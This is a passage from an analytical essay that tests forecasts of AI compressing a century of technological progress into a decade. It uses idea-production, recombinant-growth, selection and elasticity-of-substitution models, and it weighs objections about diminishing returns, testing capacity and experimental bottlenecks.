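Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had previously worked at OpenAI, made the most extreme of these forecasts, which also covers the narrowest field. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that automated researchers would compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. He estimated that better algorithms make AI about three times more efficient each year, and that a decade of progress would therefore make it at least 100,000 times more efficient.

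He expected companies to have enough chips by 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon afterwards to run each one at 100 times human speed. In 2024, a leading laboratory had a few hundred people doing AI research. He focused on this field because a machine can do all of the work on a computer, without robots or clinical trials. He expected progress in other fields to follow over several years.

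From a million times more research effort he assumed only a tenfold faster pace. That sounds cautious, but diminishing returns could use up even an advantage of a million. The idea production function can show how, with $A$ now standing for the efficiency of AI algorithms. To get 100,000-fold progress in one year at a constant level of effort, the effort needed is:

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Multiple of present effort |
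|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 87,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 7.5 billion |

A million-fold increase in research effort is enough in the first two rows but far from enough in the third. Doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency in the first two rows, but raises it by only about 41% in the third. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling effort has generally more than doubled performance. These estimates favour Aschenbrenner's view, but they come from increases in effort far smaller than a million-fold.

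They also come from periods when the computing power available for experiments was growing along with the number of researchers. If many automated researchers were added suddenly, they would have to share the existing chips. Aschenbrenner called this the most important bottleneck, but argued that automated researchers would get at least ten times more out of the same chips by avoiding bugs, testing ideas on small models first and having better intuitions about which experiments to run. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding mistakes and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

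Aschenbrenner credited the best counterargument to his friend James Bradbury. Universities already employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers who contribute little to the most advanced models, which suggests that adding researchers may not speed up progress much. One likely explanation is that they have few chips to experiment on, in which case automated researchers might have the same problem. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that the tenfold acceleration would arrive by 2028.

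AI researchers as a group have been much less certain. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen after machines could outperform people at every task. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. Asked about an argument that AI doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster in under five years, the median respondent said it was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. These answers have hardly changed since 2016. The respondents know a lot about AI, but not necessarily about what limits progress in medicine or manufacturing.

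### Hanson's objections in the same model

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson argued that faster calculation, whether from greater intelligence or a faster clock, brings a one-time drop in the cost of some kinds of production. The economy would jump to a higher level and then grow at its old rate. He saw little in the economics of growth to suggest that faster thought would permanently raise that rate.

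He also argued that tasks get harder as people use up the easy gains. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of schooling adds less. Average IQ scores had risen for most of a century, but the rise had not accelerated. Computers had made chip engineers far more capable, but chips had kept improving at the same pace because, he wrote, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

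The idea production function can represent both objections, since $\beta$ makes tasks harder and a one-time speed-up multiplies $S$ once. We again set $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, with effort growing by 4% a year, and suppose that all research suddenly and permanently becomes ten times faster.

| Years after the speed-up | Growth of technology per year | Years of ordinary progress so far | Lead over the old path, in years |
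|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 29 | 24 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 44 | 34 |
| 20 | 1.7% | 65 | 45 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 104 | 54 |

Growth jumps from 1% to 10% and then falls back towards 1%, as Hanson expected. It falls even though the researchers keep working at the same speed, because they exhaust the easier ideas ten times sooner. Technology ends up about 1.8 times higher than it would have been, which puts it about 58 years ahead of its old path.

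Hanson is therefore right about the long run, but the first decade would still bring 44 years of progress. A single speed-up would have to be about 109-fold to bring a full century of progress in that decade, and the decade after that would bring only about 23 years' worth. So a forecast of one compressed century can be correct even if Hanson is right that the acceleration does not last.

The eventual lead is 58 years because effort growing at 4% a year takes about that long to increase tenfold anyway, and the speed-up brings that increase forward. Each further tenfold increase in the number of minds adds another 58 years, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. A gain in serial speed is worth more when parallel work involves duplication. With $\lambda = 0.5$, making the same minds ten times faster puts technology about 115 years ahead, again provided that the experiments speed up with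 them.

### If the speed-ups keep coming

Good, Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner all expected more than one speed-up, and repeated speed-ups act much like a higher growth rate. In the model with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, a new tenfold speed-up every ten years would eventually bring about 68 years of progress per decade. A tenfold speed-up every 6.4 years would sustain a century of progress per decade, with effort rising about 55-fold every decade.

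MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario stays far above that pace for ten years. Effort could not keep rising so fast for much longer without more chips and electricity, and once it slowed, growth would fall back as it does in the table. This doesn't affect their forecast, which covers only one decade, but it does affect Vinge's expectation of a million years' developments within a century, which would require effort to keep rising extremely fast throughout.

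The speed-ups could also come from the technology itself, as an intelligence explosion requires. If each doubling of technology also doubled the speed of research, the faster research would offset part of the diminishing returns, reducing $\beta$ from 4 to 3, and long-run growth would rise from 1% to only about 1.3% a year. To cancel the diminishing returns completely, each doubling of technology would have to make research 16 times faster. With any larger speed-up, technology becomes infinite in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's series of doublings, and the model no longer describes anything that could happen.

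Technology as a whole seems very unlikely to meet that condition, since a better tractor does little to speed up research. AI software might meet it for a while, because advances in it improve the researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse give even odds to an accelerating loop, but only for software, and they expect the loop to level off eventually if it does occur.

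## The argument that speed does not show which options are worth pursuing

The forecasts of a century of progress in a decade treat research effort as a single quantity and assume that the extra researchers would choose projects about as well as today's researchers do. Some skeptics reject that assumption because producing options faster does not show which ones are worth funding and testing.

Alexander Chislenko, one of thirteen people who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, applied this thought to computers themselves. He imagined a computer that could match the intelligence of a small insect. Forty years later it might have a million times the memory and speed, but the result would only be "a lot of very fast insects". Going further would take better design methods, which slow humans would have to devise unless they evolved automatically. Computers can now do far more than insects, but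 this took both faster hardware and better methods, so their history only partly supports him.

Chislenko also gave weather forecasting as a problem where extra resources had already stopped helping. He was wrong, as forecasts have since gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, thanks to faster computers combined with better satellites and models of the atmosphere.

Chislenko doubted the quality of what faster machines would produce. Hanson raised a different objection in his reply to Finney, that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement. He gave no figures for this backlog, and a large backlog of poor ideas would not show that better ones are plentiful. His remark also combined two limits, on how many ideas people can develop and on how fast society can absorb the results, and only the first concerns choosing among ideas.

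### Weitzman's model of combined ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled invention as the combining of old ideas, much as an agricultural research station crosses plant varieties. He concluded that economic growth ultimately depends less on how many ideas people can generate than on how many they can turn into something usable.

*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) restated the model's equations. In the model's simplest version, ideas combine in pairs.

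1. An economy has $A$ useful ideas, which form $A(A-1)/2$ pairs.
2. Every newly discovered idea can pair with all the others, so each round of discovery creates a fresh batch of $H$ untried pairs. Each untried pair is an option.
3. The economy spends an amount $R$ on developing the batch, or $R/H$ on each option.
4. An option becomes a useful idea with probability $\pi(R/H)$. This probability is zero without spending and rises with spending, but never at an increasing rate.
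5. The round therefore adds $H\,\pi(R/H)$ useful ideas, which join the stock and form new pairs.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* has a numerical example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. With fractions rounded down, it runs like this:

| Round | Useful ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Useful ideas added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
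| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | depends on how many pairs anyone can test |

Suppose testing a pair costs a million dollars. The United States produced about $21 trillion of goods and services in 2020, so it could have tested 21 million pairs that year if it had spent on nothing else. That is more than enough for the sixth round but covers only about 14% of the seventh. From then on, the number of discoveries depends on the budget.

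The mathematics gives the same result. When options are very numerous, each gets very little money, and for small amounts the probability of success is roughly proportional to spending. The number of new ideas is then

$$H\,\pi\!\left(\frac{R}{H}\right) \approx H\,\pi'(0)\,\frac{R}{H} = \pi'(0)\,R$$

and $H$ has cancelled out. For example, let $\pi(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$ and let the budget be 100 units. A hundred options produce about 63 useful ideas and a thousand produce about 95. A million options produce just under 100. So multiplying the options by ten helps considerably while they are scarce, but multiplying them by another thousand adds only about 5%.

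In this model, an inventor who only produced options faster would soon make no difference. But $R$ covers everything that happens to an option after someone thinks of it, including calculation, design and the interpretation of results. Machines that did this thinking more cheaply would raise $\pi'(0)$, the number of useful ideas each unit of spending produces. Weitzman's argument therefore counts against faster generation of ideas, but not against faster thought in general.

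The model also leaves out selection, since it spreads the budget evenly over options that all have the same chance of success. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Displacing Science*, object to this whole family of theories. They report that new scientific ideas have become steadily less likely to turn into breakthroughs. They attribute this to a shift in science from displacing existing ideas towards recombining them, which they associate with how the American government funds research. They doubt that adding AI to science would reverse the decline unless scientists also changed what they work on. The success rate could also be falling simply because each idea gets less money as ideas multiply, as in Weitzman's model. If Li and colleagues are right, however, the choice of options matters more than their number.

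### Three senses of "worth pursuing"

An option can be worth pursuing because it will work, because it will repay its cost, or because people want it and its effects. The supersonic airliner Concorde worked, carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but the British and French governments never recovered what they spent developing it. Rich travellers wanted it, but many people living under possible routes did not want the noise, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land.

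More thought can settle whether an option will work only if people already know the rules that govern it. Otherwise somebody has to test it.

Whether an option will repay its cost depends on what competitors do as well as on the technology itself. Analysts can estimate manufacturing costs and likely sales, but faster invention makes competitors' actions harder to predict. A product that costs $50 million to develop and earns $10 million a year repays its cost in five years. If a better substitute ends its sales after three years, it loses $20 million.

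People's wants are even harder to work out in advance. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that consumers cannot describe their preferences for products they have never encountered. The paper recommends watching how people deal with a problem in their own lives, which takes time. Even complete information might not settle which options are worth pursuing. Two people who agree on every consequence of a supersonic airliner can still disagree about whether the time saved is worth the noise. Faster thinking could help them find exactly where they differ, but they would still have to make the choice themselves.

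*Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) draws a similar distinction for machines that do research, between searching in pursuit of a given goal and setting the goal. It argues that machine search often succeeds when people understand the boundaries of the problem and have good data, but don't know where to look in a space too large for them to search. A system that learns to recommend goals from published papers is learning from research that scientists chose to do, funders paid for and journals accepted. It might therefore predict very well what scientists will do next without showing what they ought to do.

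Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, define judgement as the ability to evaluate the practical and normative significance of actual and possible states of the world, which is broad enough to cover these questions of value. They expect human judgement to remain indispensable in parts of science for about ten years, though this is an assumption of their model, not a finding. They do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire such judgement.

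### How testing capacity limits successes

If a laboratory can test $K$ options a year and a share $p$ of them succeed, it gets $K \cdot p$ successes a year. With 50 tests and a one-in-ten success rate, it gets five successes, whether it has 500 untested options or five million.

The laboratory can get more successes by running more tests or by choosing better options. The gain from choosing better is limited because the success rate $p$ cannot exceed 1. If one option in ten succeeds now, perfect foresight would bring at most ten times as many successes from the same number of tests. If one in a thousand succeeds, it could bring up to a thousand times as many. Better selection can therefore help most in fields where most attempts fail, which are often the fields where outcomes are hardest to predict.

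Researchers can also fail to benefit from better selection. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, modelled researchers who use AI to rank candidates before testing them. They found that, under some conditions, better rankings make success more likely and shorten the search, but that researchers might not realise these gains without investing heavily in testing capacity.

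In their 2026 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues write a research team's productivity as the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. The last two correspond roughly to $p$ and $K$. Because the terms multiply, doubling the quality of the designs doubles the output even if testing gets no faster. This model is more favourable to faster thought than the stage formula, in which speeding up one stage saves at most the time that stage took. The gain from better designs is still limited, though, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

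### What an imperfect score is worth

People choose which options to test by an early score, such as an expert's rating or the result of a simulation. The score's predictive validity, $\rho$, is its correlation with the options' eventual value. A score with $\rho = 1$ ranks the options perfectly, while one with $\rho = 0$ is no better than choosing at random.

Let the scores and the true values both follow normal distributions, measured in standard deviations from the average. An option's true value $V$ is then related to its score $S$ by

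$$V = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is everything the score misses and averages zero. Now choose the option with the highest score out of $N$. Its score will on average equal the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution, which we can call $m_N$. Because the score carries no information about $\varepsilon$, the expected true value of the chosen option is

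$$E[V] = \rho\, m_N$$

The maximum grows very slowly as $N$ increases:

| Number of options | Expected maximum, $m_N$ | Value of the choice at $\rho = 0.3$ | Value of the choice at $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 |

At $\rho = 0.3$, going from 100 options to a million raises the expected value from 0.75 to 1.46 standard deviations. Doubling $\rho$ to 0.6 with only the original 100 options raises it slightly more, to 1.50. An inventor with the weaker score would need roughly two million options to match that.

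This is the most precise version of the objection, but it also shows that having more options helps. Suppose an option passes its full test if its true value is at least two standard deviations above average. An option chosen at random has about a 2% chance of passing. The best-scoring of 100 at $\rho = 0.3$ has about a 10% chance, and the best-scoring of a million has about 29%. A developer who tests one option at a time would therefore need about a third as many tests when choosing from a million options as when choosing from 100. That is a small gain for ten thousand times as many options, but it still saves a lot of time if the options take almost no effort to produce.

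The calculation assumes that $\rho$ stays the same as the number of options grows. De Freitas and colleagues give reasons to expect it to fall when people do the scoring. Evaluators facing too many ideas rely on mental shortcuts that penalize novel ones, and they give fluent AI-written proposals higher scores than the content deserves. If the increase in options cut $\rho$ from 0.3 to about 0.15, choosing from a million would be no better than choosing from the original hundred.

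The formula also assumes the options are independent, but separate sessions with AI systems tend to produce similar ideas. If half of the variation in scores is common to the whole batch, the options tend to succeed or fail together, and the expected maximum shrinks by about 29%. A million such options have the same expected maximum as only about 2,000 independent ones.

### Where volume can replace foresight

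When tests are easy to run and reliable, nobody needs to know in advance which options are good. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials as light bulb filaments, and he could succeed despite being wrong about nearly all of them. If a computer can do the testing, as when it checks a formal proof, faster machines raise $K$ along with the number of options. The capacity argument then fails, because it depends on $K$ being fixed.

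The more options there are, the more reliable a test has to be. If a test wrongly passes one bad option in a thousand, it will pass about 1,000 bad options in a batch of a million. If the batch contains ten good options, almost everything that passes will be bad. Somebody will then need to apply a better and probably slower test to the options that passed. The test must also measure what people care about. A computer can check that a proof is valid much more easily than it can tell whether anyone will find the theorem useful.

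Chislenko anticipated part of this reply. He thought highly of genetic algorithms, which improve designs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. But he expected them to be less useful where each cycle takes a long time, as with control systems for spacecraft, or where errors are too dangerous to allow, as with software for nuclear power plants. His objection is therefore weakest for options that can be tested quickly and do no harm if they fail.

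### When a few options are worth vastly more than the rest

If the value of options is normally distributed, extreme successes are very rare. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates that an inventor whose best option so far is average needs two more tries, on average, to beat it. An inventor whose best is one standard deviation above average needs about six, and one whose best is five above needs more than three million. Real inventions might be much more unequal in value than a normal distribution implies. De Freitas and colleagues describe the search for ideas as a search for outliers, in which a single exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of average ones.

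Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, worked out how the gains from searching more options depend on the distribution of their values. After $N$ options, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about $1/N$ for any distribution, but the size of the improvement depends on the distribution. If values follow an exponential distribution, the value of the best option grows only with the logarithm of $N$. If they follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value $x$ is $x^{-a}$, it grows as $N^{1/a}$.

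With a perfectly reliable test, going from 100 options to a million produces the following gains:

| Distribution of values | Growth in the value of the best option |
|---|---|
| Normal, measured from the average | 1.9 times |
| Exponential | 2.8 times |
| Pareto with $a = 3$ | 22 times |
| Pareto with $a = 2$ | 100 times |

A faster inventor could be enormously valuable in a field where the value of ideas follows a Pareto distribution. Jones found some evidence that the economy as a whole does not follow one. If it did, a constant number of valuable new ideas each year would be enough for steady growth, because each would bring a large improvement. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have instead all increased substantially, as steady growth would require if the distribution had a thinner tail. But inventors and academics also have stronger incentives to file patents and publish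 papers than they once did, so these counts are weak evidence about the value of ideas. Even if the economy as a whole does not follow a Pareto distribution, a few options could still account for almost all the value in particular fields.

Even in such a field, somebody has to recognise the exceptional option. Suppose one option in 10,000 is a great success and the rest are worthless. A quick screen passes 90% of the great successes and 1% of the worthless options. A laboratory can run 100 full tests a year.

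| Options | Worthless options that wrongly pass the screen | Great successes expected from 100 full tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100, all tested without screening | not applicable | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 8.3 |

Increasing the number of options from 100 to 10,000 makes a great success about 89 times more likely. A further increase to a million does not improve the odds, because the screen already passes as many options as the laboratory can test. At that point, cutting the screen's mistakes to a tenth produces nine times as many successes.

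A graded score could do better than this screen if its errors stayed small, because an option worth a thousand times the average would stand out. It would do little better if worthless options also sometimes got extreme scores. The reply that options differ greatly in value therefore works when the most valuable ones are easy to spot or when there is enough capacity to test almost every option.

### How far selection would speed up too

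Choosing which options to pursue takes some thought, so faster minds would affect it. In one of the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney wrote that if computers had problem-solving heuristics as powerful as people's, and billions of times humanity's computing power, their problem-solving ability might plausibly grow by a similar factor. Heuristics are rules for deciding what to try, so Finney was assuming that computers would have the judgement that Chislenko thought extra speed would not provide.

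Some such rule is essential because exhaustive search gains little from speed. A set of $n$ ingredients has $2^n$ possible combinations, so 266 ingredients have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. A searcher who can examine every combination of 40 ingredients in a year could examine every combination of about 60 in the same time if they worked a million times faster. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom the psychohistory essay quotes, wrote that inventing means choosing, but that an inventor doesn't inspect the useless combinations one by one because they never come to mind.

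Economists disagree about how long this kind of sorting can keep up. In the essay's reading of Jones, researchers sort through the possibilities at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes AI as a way to find promising connections between distant fields, where individual discoveries are less likely in its model. The essay also describes an earlier argument by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that any machine, however good, would eventually face too many combinations to search efficiently. This may well be true in the long run, but it matters little for a forecast for one decade.

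For a single decade, it matters more why early scores are wrong. Suppose one assessment of an option has a predictive validity of 0.3. If further assessments are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging $n$ of them gives

$$\rho_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-\rho^2}{n\rho^2}}}$$

Six assessments would raise $\rho$ to about 0.61, and a hundred would raise it to about 0.95. A fast mind could make a hundred assessments in very little time. If this were realistic, the objection would fail, because speed would provide the missing foresight.

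But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Assessors who have read the same papers will all miss an effect that nobody has yet observed. If half of the error variance is common to every assessment, averaging any number of them cannot raise $\rho$ above 0.41. At that limit, the best-scoring of 100 options has an expected value of about 1.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 at the start, and any further improvement has to come from new facts.

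Faster minds could get some of those facts from existing data that nobody has analysed properly, but they would need tests to get the others. Each test result can help a laboratory accept or reject one option and also make its scores for similar options more accurate. Testing capacity therefore affects both how many options a laboratory can try and how quickly its judgement improves.

### The form of the objection that survives

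Speed does contribute to selection, because faster thinkers could assess each option more thoroughly, and extra options have some value even when early scores are unreliable. The objection still holds, more narrowly, for options whose full tests are slow or expensive and whose early scores are wrong because nobody has the relevant facts. For these, a large increase in the invention rate would bring a much smaller increase in successes. The objection also holds where people disagree about which effects they want, because extra options don't resolve that disagreement.

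If the objection holds in this form, compression is limited but still possible. Take the hypothetical 20-year technology from the stage formula, and suppose its eight years of testing are spent on tests run one after another. Making invention 100 times faster cut the total to about 16 years. If the extra options also raised the pass rate from 10% to 29%, testing would take about 2.8 years and the total would fall to 10.8 years, a compression factor of 1.85.

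An inventor with perfect foresight would need only one test, lasting about ten months. Construction, approval and adoption would still take eight years, so the technology would take 8.8 years in total.

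## The argument that experiments, construction and adoption keep their own pace

Better choices alone could not shorten the remaining 8.8 years. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thought such waits were the main problem for Vinge's picture. In 2008 he published *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium, using the title to name the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

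Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing in 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a story in which such an AI works out protein folding within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories and has a working nanodevice two days later. Kelly argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Getting those data requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would still have to check it against real cells, which would grow no faster than they do now.

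One part of the story has since come true, as AI systems can now predict the shapes of most proteins. They learned to do so from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and a nanodevice did not follow within two days, as it does in the story.

Kelly's argument is strongest for problems like ageing. Ten successive experiments that each follow mice through a natural life of two and a half years take 25 years, however quickly anyone reads the results. But he was arguing against instant change. He expected AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and gave no figure, so his argument doesn't rule out a century of progress in a decade.

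Max More had taken a similar view in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He thought even a superintelligence would need money and would mostly have to work at the pace of the companies it dealt with. He noted that companies had used computers for decades before reorganising their work enough to become visibly more productive. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he allowed that physical changes might come quickly if advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed.

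### Amodei's five limits

People who forecast great compression accept some of this argument. Amodei, who expects roughly tenfold compression in biology, lists five factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve and suggests ways around some of them.

| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Experiments in a dish that replace experiments on live animals |
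| Need for data | Particle physicists lack the results to choose between their theories | A bigger accelerator, built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | None in general |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials, and people's habits | Better-run trials, or science that makes some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

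The third limit is especially severe because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they double every two days, making the starting measurements a thousand times more precise extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Faster thinking would extend it further only by leading to better measurements.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of the other limits over time. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Many are tools, such as better microscopes and cheaper genome sequencing, that make later experiments faster or more informative. He also thinks many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Smarter researchers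 might have seen this sooner, but biologists spent part of those 25 years doing the experiments that showed what CRISPR does.

### How far thought can replace experiments

How much waiting for experiments slows progress depends on whether extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. When $\sigma = 0$, more of one input can't make up for a lack of the other. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

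Suppose research needs thought, $L$, and experiments, $E$, in equal weight. Its output is then

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

which becomes $\sqrt{LE}$ when $\sigma = 1$. Now let thought become 100 times cheaper, so that a laboratory uses 100 times as much of it while running the same experiments. At $\sigma = 0.5$, output rises to

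$$\frac{1}{0.5/100 + 0.5} \approx 1.98$$

times its old level. At $\sigma = 1$ it rises to $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times.

| Elasticity, $\sigma$ | Output with 100 times the thought | Output with a million times the thought | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

The calculation for an elasticity of 0.5 is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work can be sped up. At any elasticity below 1, more thought cannot raise output above a ceiling without more experiments.

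This greatly affects the forecasts of a century of progress in a decade. When MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for physical work, they used a formula with an elasticity of 1, and their conservative scenario still gave about 170 years of progress. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, with the same 70% weight on thought and no new laboratories, research effort cannot exceed about 3.3 times today's level, and the decade brings at most about 18 years of progress.

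### Weak links in the whole economy

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, producing goods and producing ideas both consist of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Every task is essential, so even with unlimited output of all the others, total output can't exceed that of the scarcest task, which they call a weak link.

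In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even though the machines they already used kept improving.

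Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If automation continues as it has in business generally, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the extreme case where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but income still takes more than thirty years to become infinite, around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

The figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic measurement". Their results also depend on how soon machines can take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists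 talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links.

A weak link can be a mental task. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. A machine that could make that decision well would remove this weak link without building anything. The model therefore supports Kelly's argument only where the last tasks to speed up are physical ones, such as growing cells and pouring concrete.

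### The elasticity in AI laboratories

AI research doesn't need cell cultures, but Aschenbrenner's automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work and computing power can replace each other (their elasticity of substitution).

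Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity, $\sigma$, from prices. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing to staff by $\sigma$ per cent. Computing became far cheaper during those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From 27 yearly observations, they got an elasticity of 2.58. With that elasticity, 100 times as much thought would raise output about 35-fold in the equal-weight example.

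They tried a second version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments need more computing as models grow, so their cost rose faster than wages even though computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace large experiments with more staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thought adds nothing.

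Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate computing costs differently, which is low enough to create a ceiling, although 100 times as much thought would still raise output about sevenfold.

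The answer depends mostly on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments but others may not hold at larger scales. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this problem out of its model.

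Training also takes calendar time, and Chan and colleagues note that a single run can last three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms shorten the training needed to reach a given level of ability, and estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months. After four doublings, a 90-day run would take less than six days. Companies could use the time saved to run many more experiments, but a company that wanted the most capable system possible might use the whole gain to train a better one for the same 90 days.

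### Getting more from each experiment

Kelly assumed that scientists would need roughly as many experiments as they do now. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to him, argues that better thinkers might need far fewer, perhaps ten where a lesser intelligence would need a thousand. People often take much longer to see a possibility than the evidence requires. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight with passengers was in 1783. In one experiment, people recognised about 75% of faces from images of only 12 by 14 pixels.

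The balloon is good evidence that an invention can be feasible for centuries before anybody thinks of it. It doesn't show how common such cases are, and they are easy to spot only in hindsight. Recognising faces from so few pixels is weaker evidence, because people have already seen many thousands of faces, whereas nobody has comparable experience of how cells age.

*Think Twice* also gives four ways to speed up experimental work. Researchers could run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, or choose more useful ones. Chemists and biologists already use robots to test many samples in parallel, a method called high-throughput screening.

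Parallel work can sometimes shorten a wait that looks fixed. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to record 300 deaths before statisticians can tell whether the drug works, and that 1% of the patients die each year. With 10,000 patients the trial takes about three years. With 100,000 it takes about four months. A sponsor with enough money could therefore avoid much of the wait, but a four-month trial can't reveal a benefit or a side effect that takes five years to appear.

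Running more experiments at once can't help much when each experiment depends on the one before. A project with 20 successive one-year rounds takes 20 years, even if researchers run a thousand experiments in every round. If the extra results let them skip half the rounds, and better instruments halve the length of each remaining round, the project takes five years. Tenfold compression would require something like five rounds of less than five months each.

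Automated laboratories would speed up the hands-on steps of an experiment, but not steps such as growing a culture that needs five days. A laboratory staffed 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128, so robots that work no faster than people but never stop could finish the hands-on steps in about a quarter of the time.

Researchers could also choose a problem where results come sooner. *Think Twice* suggests repairing the damage that ageing causes instead of working out everything that causes it. A treatment that cleared damaged cells could show results within weeks. Doctors would still have to follow patients for years to learn whether they lived longer, but many people might ask for the treatment before then.

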